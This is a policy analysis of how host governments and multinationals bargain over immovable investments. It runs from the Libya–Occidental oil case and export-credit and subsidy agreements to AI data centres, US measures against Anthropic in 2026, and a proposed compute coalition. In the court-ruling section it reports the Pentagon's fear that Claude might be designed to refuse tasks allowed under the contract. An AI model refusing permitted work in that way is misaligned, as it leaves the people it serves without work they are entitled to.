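Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) write in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that the theory works less well for factories. They cite research from 1987 in which manufacturers, especially in high-technology industries, mostly kept the terms they had negotiated. Mexico had the most power over foreign carmakers before they arrived, because they wanted access to its market. It had less once local suppliers depended on the carmakers and the carmakers could promise more new technology.

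Even mining companies could protect themselves by building alliances. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott obtained nearly full compensation because it had allies in Chile and abroad, while Anaconda, which had none in Chile, got nothing.

### Libya and Occidental, 1970

Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in September 1969. The following January he told the country's 21 foreign oil producers that he was willing to stop production, since Libyans had lived without oil for thousands of years. He was in a strong position because the Suez Canal was closed. Tankers from the Persian Gulf had to go around Africa to reach Europe, while Libya's oil only had to cross the Mediterranean.

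His government pressed hardest on Occidental, a fairly small American company run by Armand Hammer. Unlike Exxon, Occidental had almost no source of oil outside Libya. Anthony Sampson, a British journalist who wrote a history of the oil companies, noted that Exxon knew how vulnerable this made Hammer. During 1970 Libya ordered Occidental to cut its output, eventually by roughly 40 per cent. Hammer asked Exxon for replacement oil at close to cost, and Exxon refused.

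Occidental gave in that September, accepting a higher tax rate and a higher *posted price*, the official price that Libya used to calculate tax. Three members of Oasis, a group of companies that shared a concession, also settled. According to a CIA brief from the time, the other companies planned to reject parts of the deal because they thought Libya was bluffing. The CIA expected Libya to act if they resisted, perhaps by suspending their production, which would have taken about 1.5 million barrels a day from an already tight market. By October, the other companies had accepted similar terms.

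An invented example shows why Libya started with Occidental. Suppose its demand would cost either company 15 a year.

| | Occidental | Exxon |
|---|---|---|
| Total annual profit | 100 | 1,000 |
| Profit from Libya | 90 | 50 |
| Cost of a 40 per cent cut in Libyan output | 36 | 20 |
| Cost of accepting the demand in Libya | 15 | 15 |
| Further cost if other hosts demand the same | About 0 | 150 |

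Occidental does better by settling, but Exxon does better by resisting, because its other hosts would want whatever it gave Libya. On these numbers, Exxon should have been willing to cover Occidental's entire loss of 36 to prevent the settlement. But Hammer was an unwelcome competitor, and Exxon may not have expected his settlement to spread so far.

The companies agreed in January 1971 to share oil with any of them whose output Libya cut, but this was too late to undo the settlement. Iran had already reached a new agreement with the oil companies operating there. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Libya to the Department of State*, a Libyan official had also told American diplomats that Libya would work through OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, to restrict supply and raise prices generally. Libya nationalised BP's assets in December 1971 and took 51 per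 cent of nine companies' Libyan interests in September 1973.

The companies' home government gave them limited help. According to a review of American records for H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, the United States imported little foreign oil, so higher prices would mainly hurt Europe and Japan. Washington also feared that an open confrontation between the companies and the producing countries would cause economic chaos.

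Libya had played companies against each other, much as OpenAI's reported 2017 plan would have played governments against each other. A host government could try the same tactic on AI developers. The easiest target would be a developer that trained its main model at a single foreign site, especially if its competitors preferred to see it in trouble.

### How far the theory fits data centres

A data centre's buildings, substations and grid connections are as hard to move as a pipeline, so the hold-up problem applies to both. *AI Data Center Buildout*, a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, compares data centres with mines and renewable energy projects, where governments competed for investment and later changed the terms. The comparison is sound, although the firm would profit from representing investors in such disputes. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier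 AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that a host could use its leverage against the United States in a diplomatic crisis, because relocating the capacity would be costly.

Unlike an oilfield, a data centre loses most of its value within a few years. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that rapid changes in chips may end a data centre's economic life before its owners have finished paying for it. This is bad for lenders and also limits what a host government can gain by raising its demands.

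Suppose a developer building a site spends 70 on chips that last five years and 30 on buildings and power equipment that last 25. If both lose value evenly, the developer has about 70 of that 100 at stake after two years and only 24 after five. The host government's leverage is greatest just after each delivery of chips and fades as the next one approaches. An oil-producing government's leverage does not fade in this way, because its oil stays valuable whoever pumps it.

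The developer can also withdraw its models at any time. The host would keep the chips and could run a Chinese or other open model on them, but it would lose the service its ministries and companies had learned to use, much as Mexico would have lost the carmakers' new technology.

The host has less leverage if it owns the chips, as G42 probably does at Stargate UAE. A developer that paid for the chips may have some legal protection. At least 2,608 international investment agreements are in force, and many let a foreign investor take a government to arbitration. Quinn Emanuel notes that tribunals usually award money rather than order a government to restore a permit. An award years later would help a developer that needed the computing power for its next model less than it would help its lenders.

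Other writers on AI policy have used the oil comparison to warn host governments instead. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that sell "sovereign" AI to governments with the British and American oil companies that held concessions in the Middle East. Those concessions gave the companies exclusive rights over land, and so some of the control a state normally has. Yew and colleagues worry that a government could buy a "sovereign" system and find that a foreign company still controls it. They recommend measuring how much technology the host actually receives. This fits Vernon's theory, in which a host gains power partly by learning to do without the company.

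They also acknowledge an important difference, which is that oil companies needed access to a resource the host already had, while AI companies offer to bring the resource with them. A Gulf government could expel an oil company and find another to pump its oil, but expelling a chip supplier would not enable it to make advanced chips.

### The agreement on export credits

An *export credit* is a loan, guarantee or insurance policy that helps a foreign customer buy a country's exports. In the 1970s, governments competed to offer the easiest terms, and many people feared an "export credit war", according to BCR's *The OECD Arrangement on Guidelines for Officially Supported Export Credits*.

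Suppose a buyer borrows $100 million for a power plant when the market interest rate is 10 per cent. The exporting country's government lends the money at 5 per cent, and the buyer repays it in ten equal yearly instalments plus interest. The loan is worth about $19 million to the buyer today, almost as good as a 19 per cent discount on the plant. If the buyer had 15 years to repay, the loan would be worth about $25 million. So if governments agreed to limit only interest rates, they could still compete by offering longer repayment periods, unless the limit removed the subsidy completely.

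As with the nuclear suppliers' extra plants, matching offers cancel each other out, and here the buyer keeps the subsidy.

Twenty countries, including the United States, Japan and the nine members of the European Economic Community, adopted limits in 1978 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries. The limits set a minimum down payment, a minimum interest rate and a maximum repayment period. Governments then added rules as they found other ways to subsidise buyers. The table draws on the OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026).

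| Way to subsidise the buyer | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Long repayment period | 8.5 years for rich countries and 10 for others until 2023; up to 15 since |
| Low interest rate | Minimum rates, based on market rates for every country since 1995 |
| Aid that the buyer must spend on the donor's exports | At least 35% of its value must be a gift, under a 1987 agreement; since 1992, none for richer developing countries or for projects that could attract commercial finance, with narrow exceptions |
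| Cheap insurance against default | Minimum premiums, agreed in 1997 |

The rule on aid made donors give more so that it would be expensive to disguise an export subsidy as aid. A government that had to give away 35 per cent of a deal's value would do so less often than one that could win the order by giving away 20 per cent, the minimum before 1985.

GTR's *OECD Arrangement secures modernisation deal* describes the Arrangement, which is not a formal OECD act, as a "gentlemen's agreement". It has lasted anyway because members can see and answer each other's offers. They have to notify each other of certain offers in advance, and they exchange information, according to EXIM, the American export credit agency. A member gains little by cheating with unusually generous terms, because others can match them. Members also have a reason to comply under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which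 exempt loans that follow the Arrangement's interest-rate rules from the ban on export subsidies.

The main gap is that China never joined. Its state banks became some of the world's largest export lenders and could offer terms that members could not. Talks with China and other countries on wider rules began in 2012 and stopped in 2020 without an agreement. Members relaxed their own limits in 2023. Banks and borrowers had asked for this, and Chinese competition was probably another reason.

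Outsiders sometimes accept part of the Arrangement without joining it in full. Brazil did so in 2007, when it accepted the rules on aircraft after a long dispute with Canada at the WTO over subsidies for their regional jets. Only a few countries made such aircraft, and each could see how much the contest was costing it.

The Arrangement could already apply to AI exports. If EXIM lends a foreign buyer money for Nvidia chips under the American AI Exports Program, it has to follow these limits. But a 15-year limit on repayment barely constrains a loan for chips that the buyer will replace in five years. The Arrangement also doesn't cover equity investments, which are an important part of the Gulf deals.

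### Limits on subsidies inside the European Union

Exporters' governments compete with each other through export credits. Vernon also studied contests among host governments, which he called "locational tournaments". In his last book, published in 1998, he urged governments to use fewer subsidies to attract companies, but he thought the world was not ready for a strong global agreement on multinationals. He saw more promise in regional agreements, according to *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000).

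The European Union has the strongest limits on governments bidding for investment. Its treaties generally ban *state aid*, meaning a subsidy or tax break that favours particular companies and could distort trade between member countries. The European Commission can allow exceptions, for example to help poorer regions, but governments have to notify it of large subsidies and wait for approval before paying them.

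In 2014 the Commission applied this to a BMW factory for electric cars in Leipzig. Germany wanted to give BMW €45 million. The Commission found that building in Leipzig would cost BMW €17 million more than building in Munich, and allowed only that much. That amount could change BMW's decision, and the other €28 million would have paid BMW for a choice it would already have made. American states have no outside body to make this check, so Tennessee had to guess what Volkswagen needed.

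If a government gives a company illegal aid, the Commission can order it to recover the money with interest. In 2016 it told Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland joined Apple in fighting the order because it hoped to remain attractive to other companies, but the EU's highest court upheld the order in 2024. A company that accepts a generous offer from an EU country may therefore have to repay the money, even if that country does not want it back.

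EU state-aid rules do not bind countries outside the EU, and they let member governments compete through general tax cuts, because these do not favour particular companies. In 2023, after the United States introduced large subsidies for clean technology, the Commission began to let member countries match some foreign offers. Germany used this exception to promise Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, €902 million for a factory that might otherwise have gone to the United States. Northvolt went bankrupt in 2025. The exception may have been necessary to keep the factory in Europe, but it gave companies a reason to get an American offer first.

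### The Kansas–Missouri truce

Kansas City lies on the border between Kansas and Missouri, and for years both states paid companies to move a few miles across it. In 2019 they agreed to stop using state incentives to move existing jobs from one side of the metropolitan area to the other. Laura Kelly, the governor of Kansas, said in a statement from her office that such moves produced an "illusion of success at a high cost to both states". Some people hoped other states would copy the truce, according to Route Fifty's *Kansas v. Missouri stadium battle shows how states are reigniting border wars* (2024).

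KSHB 41 reported that Missouri put its side of the truce into law, while Kansas relied on an order from Kelly. Neither state could fine the other for breaking the truce, and the only penalty was the risk that the other would start bidding again.

In June 2024 Kansas expanded a programme that could help pay for new stadiums, hoping to attract the Chiefs football team and the Royals baseball team from Missouri. The mayor of Kansas City, Missouri, said this had restarted the border war. Kansas governor Laura Kelly disagreed, according to ABC News' *A Missouri mayor says a fight over jobs is back on*. Missouri then offered its own incentives. Missouri's legal limits expired in August 2025, and the next month the Kansas City council voted unanimously to withdraw its consent to the truce, according to KCUR (2025).

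Kansas won the Chiefs that December. It is expected to pay about 60 per cent of a project that includes a $3 billion stadium and a $300 million training centre, according to the Johnson County Post. Its share of those two buildings alone would be almost $2 billion. The Sentinel reported in *Chiefs' stadium deal appears to violate 2019 Kelly executive order* (2026) that Kelly's administration would not answer questions about whether the deal broke her order. Missouri's side of the truce had already ended, so Kansas was no longer getting much in return for keeping its own.

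A truce can survive small temptations and still fail over a large one. Suppose the truce saves each state 20 a year, and officials discount future savings at 10 per cent a year. The truce is then worth 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 to each state, so a state would gain by breaking it for a football team worth 300 but not for a company worth 30. A governor who expects to leave office in three years may count only the next three years of savings, worth about 50, and break the truce for a much smaller gain.

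Large data centres are more like the football team, because a government may see only one or two projects on the scale of Stargate UAE in a decade. The future savings from a truce may therefore look small next to the project on offer.

### The 15 per cent minimum tax

The global minimum tax deals with cheating differently, by letting another country collect the shortfall when one country taxes below the minimum. More than 140 countries and territories approved the plan through a group organised by the OECD. It applies to multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15 per cent tax in every country where they operate.

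Suppose a company earns a taxable profit of 100 in a country that charges it only 5. Under the original design, governments could collect the missing 10 in this order:

1. the host country, through a *domestic top-up tax*;
2. the country where the group has its parent company;
3. other countries where the group operates.

A host country gains little by offering a tax rate below 15 per cent, because the company will pay the difference to some government anyway. The host might as well collect it. No tribunal has to punish the host, since other governments have a reason to collect the difference if it doesn't.

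The United States supported the plan in principle but never adopted the model rules, as the law firm Fenwick explains. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. It dropped the proposal when the other G7 governments agreed to an exemption, which 147 countries and territories accepted in January 2026. The exemption applies to groups with parent companies in qualifying countries, and at the time only the United States qualified, according to RSM.

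Since 1 January 2026, groups based in the United States can therefore avoid the second and third steps. They still owe any domestic top-up tax that a host charges, according to EY (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) explains the official justification, which is that American law already taxes their domestic and foreign profits heavily enough. The American minimum tax on foreign profits gives this argument some support, but that tax combines profits from different countries, so a company can offset a very low rate in one host with a higher rate in another.

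The change matters for AI because Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the best-known frontier developers are American. India, for example, offers a tax holiday to foreign cloud providers. If it charges Google no domestic top-up tax on a data centre's profits, other countries can no longer collect that tax under the global minimum tax scheme. This makes India's offer worth more to Google than it would have been under the original rules. Critics quoted by RegFollower say the exemption favours powerful multinationals and locks in billions in lost revenue.

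Data centres would have got some relief from the minimum tax even without the American exemption. The rules exempt from the top-up an amount of profit equal to at least 5 per cent of the value of a company's buildings and equipment in the host country. For a $37.9 billion gigawatt site, that exempts about $1.9 billion of profit in the first year, and less as the chips lose value. The minimum tax therefore does least to stop states bidding for investment with expensive equipment and few staff.

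### When agreements among bidders hold

An agreement should be easier to keep if there are few bidders, they can see each other's offers, cheating brings a penalty, and no large outsider can undercut them. The four agreements meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Agreement | Bidders | Visibility of offers | Penalty for cheating | Large outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export credits | 20 countries at first | Members notify each other | Others match the offer | China |
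| EU state aid | 27 countries | Governments notify the Commission | The company repays the aid with interest | The United States and China |
| Kansas–Missouri | 2 states | Mostly public | The other state resumes bidding | None for moves within Kansas City |
| Minimum tax | More than 140 countries and territories | Companies report to tax authorities | Another country collects the tax | The United States |

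The truce had the fewest bidders and no large outsider, yet it is the only one of the four cases that has ended. EU state-aid control covers many more bidders and has lasted since the 1950s, helped by the Commission's power to take the money back. Penalties therefore seem to matter more than having few bidders, although four cases are too few to be sure. The nuclear suppliers' guidelines held fairly well without formal penalties, perhaps because the suppliers feared a new nuclear power more than losing a sale.

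An agreement can survive an outsider. China weakened the export-credit limits, but members still benefit from not undercutting each other. The United States did more damage to the minimum tax because so many of the companies the tax targeted are based there, and because it could threaten countries that tried to apply the tax.

Countries bidding for data centres would find all four conditions hard to meet. Small states such as Trinidad and Tobago and Mauritius now want AI data centres, and Malaysia already attracts many, according to GZERO Media (2026). Much of what hosts offer is in private contracts, and outside the EU no authority can make a developer return a subsidy. If the Gulf states agreed to limit their offers, India or Malaysia could still outbid them.

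The United States could impose a limit on many hosts at once by making it a condition of chip licences. But it wants the data centres for itself, and its states give them large tax exemptions. Other governments would have good reason to object to a limit that applied to Abu Dhabi but not to Virginia.

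## What governments have done about AI firms' bargaining

Governments already have several tools to limit how AI developers bargain with other states, though they created most of these tools for other purposes. The table runs from those that can stop a deal at once to those that work only while everyone agrees to them. Chip licences, which the US government uses to influence where developers build, belong near the top.

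| Tool | Bargaining it can stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control over access to models | Offering a foreign government the best models, early or exclusively | Cannot recall weights that someone has already copied |
| Investment review | Selling a foreign state votes, board seats or technical information | Small stakes without such rights |
| Procurement pressure | Foreign deals by a developer that wants to sell to its own government | Developers that can do without the government's business |
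| Market-access rules | Threats to move offices or data centres to escape a law | Developers can still delay or withhold products |
| Voluntary accords | Only what the signatories choose to give up | No legal penalty |
| Agreements among states | Playing the members against each other | Outsiders, and members that cheat |

In 2026 the US government used two of these tools against Anthropic. The disputes show how much pressure a home government can put on a developer, and how allies react when it does, though neither was about a foreign deal.

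### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It would not let the military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose and did not want a supplier deciding what those purposes were.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that officials had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The designation required military contractors, suppliers and partners to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

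The demand on contractors was the most dangerous part for Anthropic. The company had just raised $30 billion and could survive without a $200 million contract. But Amazon, which built Anthropic's largest known cluster, also sells cloud services to the Pentagon. If Amazon had complied fully with the demand, Anthropic could have lost much of its computing power.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models running in national security systems, contrary to what the government had argued.

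The government's behaviour weakened its case that Anthropic was a supply risk. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. That would have treated the company as essential to national security. Officials also kept discussing the use of Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, for sensitive work.

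The other case concerned a designation under a different law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed under the contract. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions, but held that the question under this law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

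The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

This narrower power is still useful against foreign bargaining. If a developer changed its models at a foreign investor's request, the Pentagon could make the same argument about hidden restrictions, probably with more public support. But the threat works best when the government can easily buy elsewhere. The Pentagon could do without Claude because it also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its continued interest in Mythos suggests it was less willing to lose access to Anthropic's newest work.

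Pressure on a developer at home can also give other governments a chance to attract it. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that British officials had drawn up proposals to persuade Anthropic to expand in Britain, including a larger London office and a second stock-market listing. Neither would have freed the company from American law. The episode shows Britain courting Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic played the two governments against each other by using Britain's interest as a threat in its dispute with Washington.

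### The June 2026 order on access to models

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Both products were versions of the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group.

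Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

Amazon and other companies had warned the government that users could misuse the models by getting around their safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. It also said officials had given it only verbal evidence, which made the government's account hard to check.

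Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

#### The legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Lutnick's letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

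Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second power is an odd basis for the order, because the order also covered Canadian programmers and Dutch banks.

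It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked this power.

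The department could answer that access passes on some of the technology, because a foreign developer can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a method known as *distillation*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak. When someone shares a program with a foreigner in the United States, export rules apply to its human-readable source code but not to the version a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from that version.

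According to Lawfare, the order nevertheless had at least a plausible legal framework, unlike the supply chain label. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Lutnick lifted it a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it was legal. Even an order of uncertain legality can harm a developer, which has to comply while it waits for a court and could lose a foreign customer in the meantime.

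#### How Washington lifted the order

The restrictions lasted 18 days:

- **12 June:** Lutnick imposes the licence requirement.
- **26 June:** He exempts selected "trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. About 100 organisations regain access.
- **30 June:** He lifts the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Anthropic begins to restore general access.

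In return, Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models, according to a Financial Times report cited by Engadget. It is unclear how much Anthropic conceded, because it had said on the first day that it already monitored the models for attacks and kept customer data for 30 days to study them.

Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreigners than with Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". The Pentagon dispute makes this plausible. But on 26 June another developer said it was limiting a new model to trusted partners at the government's request, so officials were also concerned about powerful models from other companies.

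The order shows that Washington can stop a developer from offering its best model to a foreign government, even if the developer has no American site or investor to lose. It also makes legitimate offers less valuable. A country that pays for a data centre to run American models now knows that Washington can withdraw them overnight, so it should pay less or ask for a guarantee.

#### How allies reacted

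Before the US export order, Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Claude Mythos Preview to test for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). The order treated allies no better than rivals. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more control over its technology. Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, the French presidential candidate from Emmanuel Macron's party, and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders also called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

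Macron tried to negotiate by bringing the G7 leaders together with Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and other technology executives in Evian on 17 June to discuss giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. He had also discussed options with Amodei directly, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The exemptions that Lutnick granted nine days later also used the phrase "trusted partners", but Anthropic described the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure, so Macron's effort did not produce early access for Europe.

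European researchers disagreed about what to do next. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

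Röttger's plan is more realistic for the next few years, because Europe lacks the large data centres and power supply that frontier training needs. But a contract with Anthropic would not bind the Commerce Department, so the promise of access would be worth little unless it came from the US government, perhaps as part of a trade agreement.

In a Brookings commentary, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) argued that the order undercut Washington's own campaign to export American AI. The order also made Chinese open models more attractive, because Washington cannot switch them off.

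### Reviewing foreign investors

Governments can review foreign investment in AI developers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, examines foreign purchases of American companies, and the president can block or reverse them. The committee can also review a small stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, nonpublic technical information, or a say in important decisions.

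This could stop a developer from offering a foreign state real control in exchange for capital, but it is less useful against the known Gulf investments. A state-owned investor must generally notify the committee before buying 25 per cent or more of the votes in such a company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a quarter of the shares would cost about $241 billion, almost five times what the Abu Dhabi fund MGX raised that year.

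A fund that owns less than 1 per cent of a developer and has no special rights may never need approval, even if the developer is keen to please it before the next funding round.

### What the EU can do to a foreign developer

The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it and to follow rules on training material and copyright. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

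Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

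These duties depend on where a developer sells, so threatening to relocate gives it little leverage against them. European governments may still soften the rules to attract investment. In July 2026, the EU postponed a separate set of rules on high-risk uses of AI, which will now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

The Act also gives Europe no right to a model that a developer or its home government withholds. In June 2026 the Commission could have set conditions for selling Fable 5 in Europe, but it could not have made Anthropic sell the model against an American order. The Act does not limit the money a developer may take from a foreign state or the promises it may make in return.

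### The White House Accord and the US–China dialogue

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

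None of these terms limits what a company may offer or accept abroad. An auditor could check whether a developer had made an exception to its safety rules for a foreign investor, but only if the developer requested that check. The six signatories could also agree not to compete by weakening safeguards for host governments. That would address Amodei's complaint that Anthropic could not refuse Gulf money on its own, though an agreement among competitors to refuse certain deals might raise antitrust problems.

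A few days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China–US AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The announced terms do not restrict either country's dealings with the Gulf, Africa or anyone else. American officials can still justify a chip licence by warning that the buyer might otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers, and Chinese companies can offer cheap models to countries disappointed by Washington.

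The dialogue could still make a scheme like OpenAI's 2017 plan harder to carry out. If a company claimed that China was about to fund it, American officials would now have a regular way to ask Beijing whether that was true. They might not believe the answer, but inventing a rival bid would be riskier for a developer.

### The proposal for a compute coalition

Washington's controls can stop an American developer but do little to stop host governments from outbidding each other. *The Compute Coalition*, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, proposed that democracies work together to host AI infrastructure through a loose network, without a treaty organisation or a fixed list of members. It would include the United States and allies such as Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU countries, and probably India. Members would keep working with the Gulf states but avoid depending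 on them.

Phillips-Robins advised the US commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025, while the department was preparing the Diffusion Rule. The proposal keeps one of that rule's main ideas, better access to advanced chips for trusted countries, but would have Washington negotiate the terms with its allies instead of imposing them.

#### What members would share

The members would agree on standards for data-centre security and on common rules for transparency, outside testing and incident reports. Their investment-review bodies would decide faster on projects from other members. Members that met the standards would get preferential access to chips, so that companies would find it easiest to build in member countries.

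The United States would gain sites, electricity and political support that it increasingly lacks at home. The United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. The Gulf states together produced just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total, so they could not easily replace that group.

Countries that host data centres would gain tax revenue and more influence. A government can inspect a data centre on its territory and, in an extreme case, threaten to shut it down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this power to that of oil exporters, and think that even a single-digit share of the world's compute could let a country do real harm to others. This power is the best answer to Europeans who ask what they would get from hosting American companies, though using it once would probably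 drive away future investment.

#### The modelling behind it

The proposal is based on the finding that speed matters more to developers than tax or electricity prices. In the model, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, and future income is discounted at about 6 per cent a year. A three-month delay costs the developer $178 million, slightly more than moderate tariffs on servers would, and an 18-month delay costs $877 million.

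Small changes in speed can therefore change the countries' ranking. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If Indian projects took a year less, India would rise from fifth to second.

Besides public money, governments can offer faster approvals. India's tax holiday could save the owner of a 100-megawatt site more than $500 million, about as much as a year's head start is worth. A government that shortened its approvals by a year could make a similarly attractive offer without giving up tax revenue.

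The estimates of speed are the weakest part of the model. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues averaged 20 projects tracked by Epoch AI, which gave 13 months for sites with their own generators and 25 for sites on the grid. They then raised these figures to 18 and 30, partly because they expected future projects to be slower. For sites on India's grid, they relied mainly on two projects. The UAE's estimated lead over the United States is only two months, less than the five months they added to the American figures.

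The model also assumes that every country's data centres earn the same revenue, although cloud prices in South Korea were 23 per cent higher than elsewhere when checked. The model supports the general claim that long delays are expensive, but not a precise ranking of possible members.

The coalition also wouldn't stop its members from bidding against each other. The proposal advises governments not to waste money on subsidies, but it doesn't forbid them, and it encourages members to compete on speed. Faster approval is good when it removes a pointless queue, but not when a government drops an environmental or security check that was worth the wait. Limits on one kind of concession could also push the bidding into another, as with export credits.

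#### Poorer countries

A club that values electricity, capital and technical skill has little reason to admit a country like Kenya. If members also get chips first, other countries may wait longer or pay more, and would have more reason to turn to China. Critics of the Diffusion Rule made much the same complaint about its treatment of the middle group of countries.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues can rightly reply that their network is open-ended and that a country need not host a large data centre to use AI. But countries outside the network would still have no say in standards that affect the services they buy. Members could reduce the problem by guaranteeing outsiders access to computing at ordinary prices and by admitting any country that meets the security rules, however small its contribution.

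#### Washington's power over its partners

American companies control most of the chips and models that coalition members would use, so joining could make allies more dependent on Washington. The June order showed the possible consequences of that dependence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that allied governments have good reason to worry about American reliability, but they consider American technology and capital indispensable. They also warn that erratic diplomacy could wreck the coalition.

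Allies could ask for protection before they join. Washington might promise, for example, to give members notice before it restricts a model and to exempt hospitals and critical infrastructure. It would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and it would decide what counted as an emergency. Members that host a lot of American computing would be better placed to object than those that had only bought access, which would have little leverage.

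#### Cheating by a member

If a common security check delayed a data centre by three months, a member government that secretly skipped it could save a developer about $178 million per 100 megawatts, or around $1.8 billion for a gigawatt site if costs grew in proportion. The government could offer this large concession without spending anything, and other members might soon feel they had to match it.

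The coalition can survive one defection if its members notice it and respond. Inspectors could check each large site before its chips arrived, and if a country cheated, the US government could send its next shipment elsewhere. That penalty would be better than the one Kansas and Missouri had, because it would fall on the country that cheated without requiring the others to resume bidding.

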